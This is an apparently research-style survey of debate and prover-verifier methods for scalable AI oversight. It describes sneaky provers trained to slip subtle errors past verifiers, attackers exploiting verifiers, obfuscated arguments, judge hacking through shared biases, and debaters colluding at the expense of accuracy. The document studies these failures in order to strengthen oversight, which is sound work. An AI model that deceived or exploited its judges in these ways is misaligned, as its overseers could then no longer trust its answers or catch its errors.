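The researchers measured robustness with the stricter kind of test described above, training separate attackers against the verifier from each round using three different rewards. The attackers generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and the verifier's size made a large difference.

| Verifier's compute compared with the prover's | What happened |
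|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after the initial round, within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the provers were accurate but hard to check |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check solutions at all. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both sizes. If the pattern is real, a judge should be weaker than the debaters, but not by too much.

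The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round. The sneaky prover went from making several obvious errors in a solution to making a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they were as good at judging these as they were at judging the original model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

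A prover trained only to get the right answer was even more accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues call the checkable prover's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They think developers could avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the solution for a reader.

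In one variation of the training loop, the prover earned the verifier's score if its solution was correct or incorrect as its role required, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This put fitting the role ahead of convincing the verifier. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slow to become convincing, and the verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers think the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell right solutions from wrong ones by style without learning to check them. Retraining therefore needs fresh examples of deception in which the wrong solutions look like the right ones.

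The other variation had no roles. The prover's only reward was the verifier's score, as in RLHF, and it trained until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The researchers then added correct and wrong solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data and started another round. In most cases, accuracy took longer to collapse each round. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without a collapse. But these verifiers only sometimes became more robust to the other kinds of attack, and there was no clear sign that people found the solutions easier to check. Retraining evidently works best against the kind of exploitation that produced the training data.

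All of these experiments used correct answers as labels, so Irving and colleagues' warning applies. They usefully show that a much smaller judge can become hard to fool if somebody knows the answers, but they didn't test training on human verdicts. The problems were easy and came from one set. The verifier also read one solution at a time, with nobody to criticise it, and Kirchner and colleagues point out that this is closer to consultancy than to debate.

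### Debates about cases the debater hasn't studied

Even with good labels, the judge needs to practice on debates like those it will face later. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that decides whether YouTube videos promote scams. A prosecutor and a defender each give an opening speech and a rebuttal. A program checks that their quotations and references to video frames match the video. The judge then reads the debate and also looks at the video's frames and text.

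One test video offers viewers a chance to win a $50 Walmart gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. The prosecutor argues that the video offers a reward in return for an action, as scams do. The defender replies that it asks for no payment or login details. Both quote the video accurately, so the judge has to decide which interpretation is right. It correctly rules that the video is an ordinary promotion.

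The researchers trained the debaters to imitate arguments that GPT-5.5 had written for both sides of a debate about each training video. The judge could have trained on GPT-5.5's arguments too, but the debaters were much smaller models and might argue differently. Another option is to train the judge on the finished debaters' own debates about the same videos, but the debaters may argue better about videos they trained on than about new ones.

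Wang and colleagues solved this with cross-fitting. They divided the training videos into two halves, trained one debater on each, and had each debater argue about the half it hadn't seen. They trained the judge on these debates, on debates by GPT-5.5, and on a quarter of the videos without any debate. They trained a new debater on all the videos for final use.

The table shows results for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The last column covers 543 harmless videos with features that also appear in scams.

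| Judge | Accuracy on all test videos | Harmless lookalikes flagged as scams |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without debates | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Trained on debates, but not shown one in the test | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on debates and shown one in the test | 93.4% | 4.4% |

Debate reduced false alarms on lookalikes from about 41 videos to 24, and about half of the improvement remained when the judge saw no debate. Part of the improvement came from a stricter standard for calling something a scam, since the share of real scams the judge caught also fell, from 87.4% to 85.3%.

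The judge also became much harder to mislead. After training on debates, the share of its correct verdicts that a single misleading speech turned into wrong ones fell from 12.9% to 2.2%. When the judge heard both sides, the share fell from 3.3% to 0.2%. A model from a different company improved similarly. However, GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading speeches for both training and testing, so the judge was tested on the same kind of argument it had trained on.

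Wang and colleagues didn't test a judge trained without cross-fitting, so nobody knows how much cross-fitting contributed. Their debaters never trained on the judge's verdicts, so they had no chance to search for its weaknesses. Cross-fitting is still a sensible precaution for the longer loop, because a judge that practices only on questions the debaters have rehearsed may be unprepared for how they argue about new ones.

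### A judge who uses the current model

Another way to keep the judge up to date is to let a person consult the current model while judging. The judge then improves whenever the model does, without waiting for retraining. This idea comes from iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018.

In amplification, a person who can't answer a question breaks it into smaller ones. For the vacation question, these might be whether the passport will arrive in time and which place is warmer in January. The model answers the smaller questions, and the person combines its answers into one. The developers then train the model to give that combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can handle harder questions with the improved model's help.

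Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that chooses the smaller questions, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner's role is similar to the other debater's, but it learns by imitating the questions people ask, whereas a debater learns by trying to win.

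In their ideal mathematical versions, debate and amplification can handle the same problems. Debate with perfect players reaches PSPACE, which is both the class of games with polynomially many moves and the class of problems that one can solve by splitting them up to a polynomial depth. In practice, their training differs because a debate produces one verdict on the whole exchange, while amplification gives feedback on each step and, in its simplest form, needs only imitation.

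Debate has an advantage over amplification when useful questions are hard to think of. If a person can compare two vacation destinations at a time, a debate needs only two statements, because the opponent can name a better place if there is one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in pairs, then the winners in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten levels for a thousand places. Amplification may also miss an error deep in the tree because nobody asks about it, whereas a debater trained to win has a reason to look for it. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification would gain this advantage if its Questioner trained as the Answerer's opponent.

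In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to combine the two methods, in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. In his version, people with access to the model take every part in the debate:

1. A person, helped by the model, gives an argument about the question. The record includes how they arrived at it, so that others can inspect the process.
2. A person with the same help decides whether the argument settles the question. If it doesn't, the other side gives the next argument.
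3. When the debate ends, a person with the model's help decides which side's arguments were more useful.
4. The developers train the model to win debates and also to reproduce what the assisted people wrote. They add a penalty if tools for inspecting the model find signs of catastrophic behaviour.

The method includes a copy of the model that the developers update regularly. If people consult this copy, the help they get stays the same between updates, much like a frozen judge. The developers can also shift the balance between amplification and debate by changing the length of the debates. If every debate stops after one argument, the procedure is ordinary amplification, and longer debates make it more like pure debate.

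One reader of the proposal objected in a comment that the people in the middle might change the best strategy. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who, when told to play paper, plays rock a third of the time. The best strategy against a good opponent is to play each move equally often, and to get the player to do that, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The best advice for someone who makes mistakes can therefore differ from the best advice for someone who doesn't, and the arguments for honesty in debate may not carry over. Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the process to end as amplification, and that by then the model should closely match the assisted person. Another reader noted that with a weak model, people might never consider the question settled, so the debate would never end.

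A more basic difficulty is that the model would advise the person who judges it. If it has learned to mislead people as a debater, it may also mislead the judge when advising, and the judge has no independent source to check it against. Inspecting the model could help, and Hubinger questions whether the method would produce a trustworthy model without good inspection tools. The proposal did not include experiments.

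### Retraining the judge or giving it an opponent

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than repeated updates of a reward model as AI systems become more capable, because debate uses the model in training to help the judge, and that help can improve as the model does. People who label data for retraining don't improve with the model, so their verdicts become less reliable as it advances, even though the judge then needs them more.

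This is a good argument when the labels come from people working alone, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test it. They never retrained their judge, so we can't tell from their study how retraining would have compared with a critic. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became much harder to fool without an opponent's help, but only because the researchers had the correct answers.

Retraining uses up labels, while an opponent requires computing power and makes training slower and harder to manage. Kenton and colleagues warn that if both debaters share one set of weights, learning one role may interfere with the other. They note that separate weights would need twice the memory. Kirchner and colleagues may have seen such interference, because the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round, when the same weights had also been trained for the sneaky role.

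The two methods also correct different mistakes. Retraining might have removed the judge's preference for long speeches, which the critic exploited in Kenton's early runs, because people who read a sample of those critiques could have labelled the empty ones as losing. The debaters might then not have needed a strict word limit, and the critic would have had room to explain complicated errors. Developers could use both methods by having the critic help people give better verdicts and then retraining the judge on those verdicts.

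To find out whether this works, researchers could train debaters under four conditions: with a frozen or a retrained judge, and with or without a critic. The labels would have to come from people who had read the same material as the judge, and the correct answers would be held back for the final comparison. If retraining helps only with a critic, that would support Kenton and colleagues' view that the main benefit comes from the opponent.

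## What theory says about learning from verdicts

Most debate theory assumes the debaters know how the judge will respond to any argument. The players in the PSPACE theorem, for example, can work out every winning move in advance. But debaters in training have to learn what wins from the verdicts they receive. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat this as a learning problem and ask how many wrong answers the debaters will give while they learn.

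"AI safety via debate" also gives a more general reason to focus on learning. A standard theoretical computer can probably simulate any physical one efficiently, so even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in classes like PSPACE. If a system outperforms people, that is more likely because it has learned things about the world that people haven't.

### Debating in front of an unknown judge

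The model has a proposer and a responder, who correspond to the generator and the critic. Each round has four steps:

1. The environment poses a question with two possible answers.
2. The proposer predicts one of them.
3. The proposer and responder take turns giving arguments, which the theory calls certificates.
4. The verifier reads the debate and gives a verdict for one of the answers.

The debaters see the verdict but never learn the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer predicts the wrong answer, even if the verdict matches that prediction.

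The debaters know a set of possible verifiers but not which one they face. For each verifier in the set, a proposer defending the true answer has a strategy that wins whatever the responder says, while a proposer defending the false answer does not. A verdict can still favour the false answer if a debater argues badly. Lechner and colleagues compare their work with earlier studies of learning in which the debaters never had to learn the verifier and the researchers assumed that the answer at equilibrium was correct.

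### Two certificates

The smallest example has one yes-or-no question, repeated in every round, and two certificates, A and B. One certificate forces the true verdict. With the other, the verdict is whatever the responder says. Either certificate could be the forcing one and either answer could be true, so there are four possible verifiers. Suppose the true answer is yes and A is the forcing certificate.

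| Proposer's choice | If the responder agrees | If the responder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with A | Proposer wins with the right answer | Proposer wins with the right answer |
| Yes, with B | Proposer wins with the right answer | Proposer loses |
| No, with A | Proposer loses | Proposer loses |
| No, with B | Proposer wins with the wrong answer | Proposer loses |

The proposer picks one of the four choices at random. It keeps that choice until it loses, then drops it for good and picks at random from those remaining. No other strategy has a lower expected number of losses in the worst case.

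Suppose the responder also tries to minimise its losses in the worst case. In that case the proposer starts with yes and A, and the responder loses every debate whatever it says. All of the responder's strategies are therefore equally good by this standard, including always agreeing. But if the proposer starts with no and B against a responder that always agrees, the proposer wins every round with the wrong answer and never tries anything else. The chance of this start is 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes in *T* rounds is at least *T*/4, or 250 in 1,000. The actual figure is about a third of the rounds, because the proposer can also switch to no and B after losing with no and A. In all of these runs the proposer loses at most one debate, so we can't tell from its win rate whether its answer is right.

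Lechner and colleagues avoid this by having each debater minimise its regret instead. The responder's regret is the number of debates it lost minus the number it had no way of winning. A responder that always agrees has high regret when the proposer relies on B, because it could have won those debates by objecting. A responder that always objects has no regret at all. Against this responder, the proposer loses with every choice except yes and A, and it tries 1.5 losing choices on average before finding that one. It therefore makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the run lasts. (The exact average is 1, because one of the three losing choices has the right answer.)

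The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let *M* be the number of mistakes, *L*_P and *L*_R the debates that the proposer and responder lose, and *U* the rounds in which the proposer defends the true answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. These *U* rounds contain no mistakes, and somebody loses every round, so

*M* ≤ *T* − *U* = *L*_P + *L*_R − *U*.

A proposer can always win in principle, so its regret equals its losses, and the right-hand side is therefore the sum of the two debaters' regrets. If both regrets stay small, so does the number of wrong answers.

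Reinforcement learning would probably avoid the failure in this example without any change to the reward. A critic that sometimes objected would win when the proposer used B, so training would make objections more common. Kenton and colleagues compare critiques of the same solution, which also resembles regret because it doesn't penalise a critic for losing to a solution that no critique could defeat. The example is more useful as a warning about critics that stop objecting. If a critic has learned to concede, perhaps because most solutions are correct, the generator may keep winning with a wrong answer and have no incentive to change it.

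### Partners instead of opponents

An opponent tries to win each round, although a different argument might reveal more about the judge. Two cooperating debaters could instead use their debates as experiments. In the two-certificate example, the proposer could try A and then B while the responder says no both times. A verdict of yes could then come only from a certificate that forces it, so the true answer would be yes. Two verdicts of no would mean the true answer is no. If the proposer predicts no in one of these rounds and yes in the other, the pair makes exactly one mistake.

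Opponents who minimise regret also average one mistake here, so cooperation gains little. Lechner and colleagues built another example to separate cooperation from regret minimisation. It has one question with an unknown answer, on which the verdict is correct whatever the debaters argue, and infinitely many ordinary questions. The answer to every ordinary question is no, but the proposer has to guess which of two certificates will support that answer, and a correct guess on one question doesn't help with the next.

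Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, on the special question. When the debaters are opponents, the worst case is a run of ordinary questions, where the proposer gives every answer correctly but loses half the debates by guessing the wrong certificate. No strategy has a worst-case regret below *T*/2. A proposer that ignores the verdicts on the special question and guesses at random each time also has a worst-case regret of *T*/2, so it counts as optimal, even though it is wrong half the time if the special question comes up in every round.

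The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's introduction, which describes this as a case in which opponents cannot learn. A proposer that repeats the first verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake, even though it still plays against an opponent. The example therefore shows that minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning, but not that having an opponent prevents it.

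Cooperation also requires good faith. Lechner and colleagues treat the two debaters as a single learner. They assume that both want to minimise mistakes and that the responder objects only to help the verifier reach the right conclusion. But developers can't reward the pair for avoiding mistakes, because nobody sees the true answers. If they rewarded both debaters whenever the verdict accepted the proposer's answer, the responder would have an incentive to agree, and the pair could settle on no and B. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns more generally that debaters without zero-sum rewards have an incentive to collaborate at the expense of accuracy.

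Cooperating debaters may still be worth testing, as Lechner and colleagues suggest, on problems with known answers or with models that developers have good reason to trust. But debate is meant for models that developers don't yet have good reason to trust. An opponent's incentive to win is useful because it doesn't depend on good intentions.

### What wrong verdicts cost

Some judges are harder to learn than others. Lechner and colleagues measure this with the debate learning dimension, *d*. It is the number of mistakes the best cooperating pair makes in the worst case, if the pair chooses its moves without randomness and every verdict comes from the same verifier.

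The calculation of *d* uses trees of possible events. Each branch in a tree is an answer and a full debate that the debaters could give, and it leads to a verdict and the next question. At the end of a path, several possibilities for the true answers may still be consistent with all the verdicts. The path's score is the number of mistakes the debaters have made if the least favourable possibility is correct. The debaters choose the path with the lowest score, and *d* is the highest value of that lowest score across all trees. The score must include past mistakes because the debaters never find out which of their answers were wrong.

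Suppose a judge says no unless a debater makes one particular argument out of twenty. The true answer is yes if such an argument exists and no otherwise. Each of the two debaters can test one argument per round, so they need up to ten rounds to try all twenty. Until then both answers remain possible, and the debaters can do no better than predict yes and no equally often. Half of the ten predictions will be wrong, so *d* is 5.

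Now suppose that up to ten verdicts are false, and that the judge may say no even after hearing the decisive argument. The debaters can't rule out an argument until they have tried it eleven times. Testing all twenty now takes 110 rounds and leads to 55 mistakes instead of 5. In general, Lechner and colleagues prove that for every *d* there are sets of verifiers for which *k* wrong verdicts lead to at least on the order of *k* × *d* mistakes.

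They also describe a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any set of verifiers. It runs 4*k* copies of the best learner for error-free verdicts and predicts the answer most copies give. A randomly chosen copy picks the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict, so *k* false verdicts can affect at most *k* copies. When the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of those have received no false verdict. The chance of choosing one of them is at least 1/4, and each copy can be chosen in this way at most *d* times, so the average number of mistakes is at most 4*k* × *d* × 4 = 16*kd*.

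In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after every prediction, *k* wrong labels cause about *k* extra mistakes, plus smaller terms, so a learner with 1% wrong labels ends up wrong about 1% of the time. But if 1% of verdicts are wrong in a debate with *d* = 20, the debaters' error rate could be on the order of 20%.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows the value of *d* for a human judge or a language model. Real training has the advantage that it can run many debates on one question and use graded scores, while Lechner and colleagues allow only one yes-or-no verdict per round. But their learner keeps track of every verifier that remains possible, which a neural network can't do, so real debaters may learn less from each verdict than the theory allows.

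Another of their examples suggests that the direction of the errors matters as well as the number. All questions have the same unknown answer, and for each question one of the four possible pairs of certificates leads to the wrong verdict. Debaters who argue at random therefore get the right verdict three times in four. By following the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. But if a further third of the rounds always produce the wrong verdict, the share of right verdicts falls to

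2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

The verdicts then contain no information. In 900 rounds, 300 false verdicts lead to 450 mistakes, as many as guessing would produce. If the 300 false verdicts had been coin flips instead, two thirds of the verdicts would have been right, and following the majority would have worked.

### Errors that lean one way

Human judges in earlier debate experiments shared biases that debaters can learn to exploit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) study this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which concerns debates that split a question into smaller and smaller parts. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

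Diversity among judges matters because a majority vote can't correct errors they all share. Suppose a debate can end at any of 1,000 narrow questions and the judge is wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate, but a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to one of the ten will win. If three judges are each wrong about ten questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of questions, so probably none of the 1,000. If all three are wrong about the same ten, the majority is still wrong about all ten.

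This makes a jury of similar AI models a weak safeguard. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training can make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. In the panels that Carro and colleagues tested, majority votes among copies of one model preserved whatever error most copies started with, and larger panels didn't help.

Discussion helped only the diverse panels, whose members differed in both their underlying models and the personal backgrounds the researchers assigned them, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The debaters also defended fixed statements, so they couldn't look for the claims a jury was most likely to get wrong, which Voudouris and colleagues consider the crucial test.

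*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a change to the rules that would let debate tolerate some systematic errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as usual. Bob may also replace human answers he declares unreliable with any answers he likes, provided that his rule for choosing which to replace covers at most a fraction ε of all questions. With perfect players, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

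A rule that covers every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy about each human answer, resetting it every time so that it can't adapt. The developers can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy has to work out in advance which answers it would reject, which could be very hard.

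The proposal also depends on what "all questions" means. If it means the questions people normally answer, people could be right 99% of the time and still be wrong in most debates, because trained debaters might lead most disputes to strange questions that make up less than 1% of the total. If it means the questions that trained debaters ask, developers can observe them but have less reason to believe that people answer 99% of them correctly.

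A reader of the post raised a related objection. If there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule 10,000 human answers. If Alice's argument depends on 300 of these answers, Bob can overrule all 300 and defeat her even when she is right. The rule would then be safe but useless. ε is also hard to measure without an answer key. The discussion under the post produced two suggestions. Developers could compare ordinary answers with those of expert teams who have much more time, or they could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly. The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but it doesn't show that this ε is large enough for safety.

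### When neither debater can find the flaw

A debate can also fail when every judgement in it is correct. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how people without expertise could get correct answers from experts. Experts debated each other on physics questions in front of lay judges. In free-form debates, the dishonest expert could avoid committing to a precise claim, so the researchers made the debaters pick one claim at a time and argue about its parts. The judges then had to accept an argument if the opponent couldn't show where it was wrong.

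This rule rewarded obfuscated arguments, a problem that Barnes and Christiano saw in their physics debates and described in 2020. When a dishonest expert gives a long argument with a hidden error, the honest expert can say only that one of the steps must be wrong. But a dishonest expert can say the same about a sound long argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example about prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that *x* is prime. Bob runs a standard test that quickly shows that *x* isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. Finding them is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and claims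 that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. He picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge checks that number, finds that it doesn't divide *x*, and rules for Alice.

A better judge wouldn't have prevented this, because the final verdict was correct and the number doesn't divide *x*. In the three-number model, the critic's chance *f* of finding a real flaw is close to zero. Training the judge to distrust long arguments that nobody can refute would make it reject honest ones too. The example is unusually favourable to Bob in one way, since he could show the judge the result of the prime test, while a physicist who only has a strong sense that an argument is wrong has nothing comparable to show.

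Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because Alice has to write out every step of her argument. For a large piece of software, she would need to document how and why every part works. The debaters would lose the main advantage of splitting a question into parts, which is that they can skip most of them.

### Making the other side find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate still splits claims but changes who has to locate the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim.

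Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten smaller claims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every claim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Since Alice can't identify the false claim, she will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's 90% is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error will be about 0.01. Her reward is proportional to his error, so it will be very small.

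In the last round, a person decides whether the chosen claim is true. Let *p* be Bob's probability, let *h* be 1 if the person says the claim is true and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if Alice said that *p* was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Her reward for the round is

*s*(*h* − *p*).

If Bob says a claim is 90% likely to be true and Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Over many such claims, if 90% are true, her gains and losses average out to zero. Alice gains on average only if she can tell true claims from false ones better than Bob can. In the earlier rounds, she can also earn a reward by exposing an inconsistency, such as when Bob gives a claim a 90% chance but his probabilities for its parts imply 60%.

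Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computing power than Alice. Their proof constructs Bob by repeatedly testing his probabilities against Alice's choices and correcting them until she can no longer tell them from the truth. This works only if Alice's strategy stays fixed throughout. The theory therefore has Alice commit to a strategy first and Bob respond, an order that training would have to approximate.

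An honest Alice can win if three conditions hold. She must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up. Each split must contain only a few claims, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false among them, and ten claims have 1,024 combinations. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't overturn the conclusion. If each smaller answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

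For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. To overturn the conclusion, errors would have to affect a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study could therefore overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. When a conclusion needs all ten of its supporting claims, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to 10%.

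If a correct argument isn't stable, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, so Alice must find a more stable argument or lose. When she submits software, for instance, she needs enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Alice can lose with a correct argument because the protocol can't distinguish unstable correct arguments from unstable false ones. An honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments, whether they are stable or not.

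The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given the answers to others). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each claim by itself.

The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*m*+1), where *m* is the depth of the splitting. A dishonest Alice can't earn much more than that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers could therefore tell from her average reward whether training had succeeded, which they can't do from a win rate in ordinary debate. But with ρ = 4 and *m* = 5, the guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change Alice's reward by almost 1 in either direction. The computation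 Bob needs also grows with the square of the precision he needs. For Alice to be right 95% of the time in this example, the formula for Bob's computation includes a factor of about 170 billion. A tighter proof might reduce these numbers, but training under the current theorem would be impractical.

Bob's probabilities can express that several claims are likely to be true or false together. This deals with related evidence within a single split, but the same study or assumption may support claims in many branches, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of dependent evidence that Bowkis and colleagues raise.

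The theorem also assumes that the human answers in the last round are correct. If people systematically get some of them wrong, Bob will do best by predicting what people will say instead of what is true, and Alice will learn to argue accordingly. Irving's proposal for overruling unreliable answers addresses this, but it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, while prover-estimator debate was designed for real debaters, whose computing power is limited. In 2025 Irving expected that something useful would still hold if the two were combined, though he said he wasn't confident.
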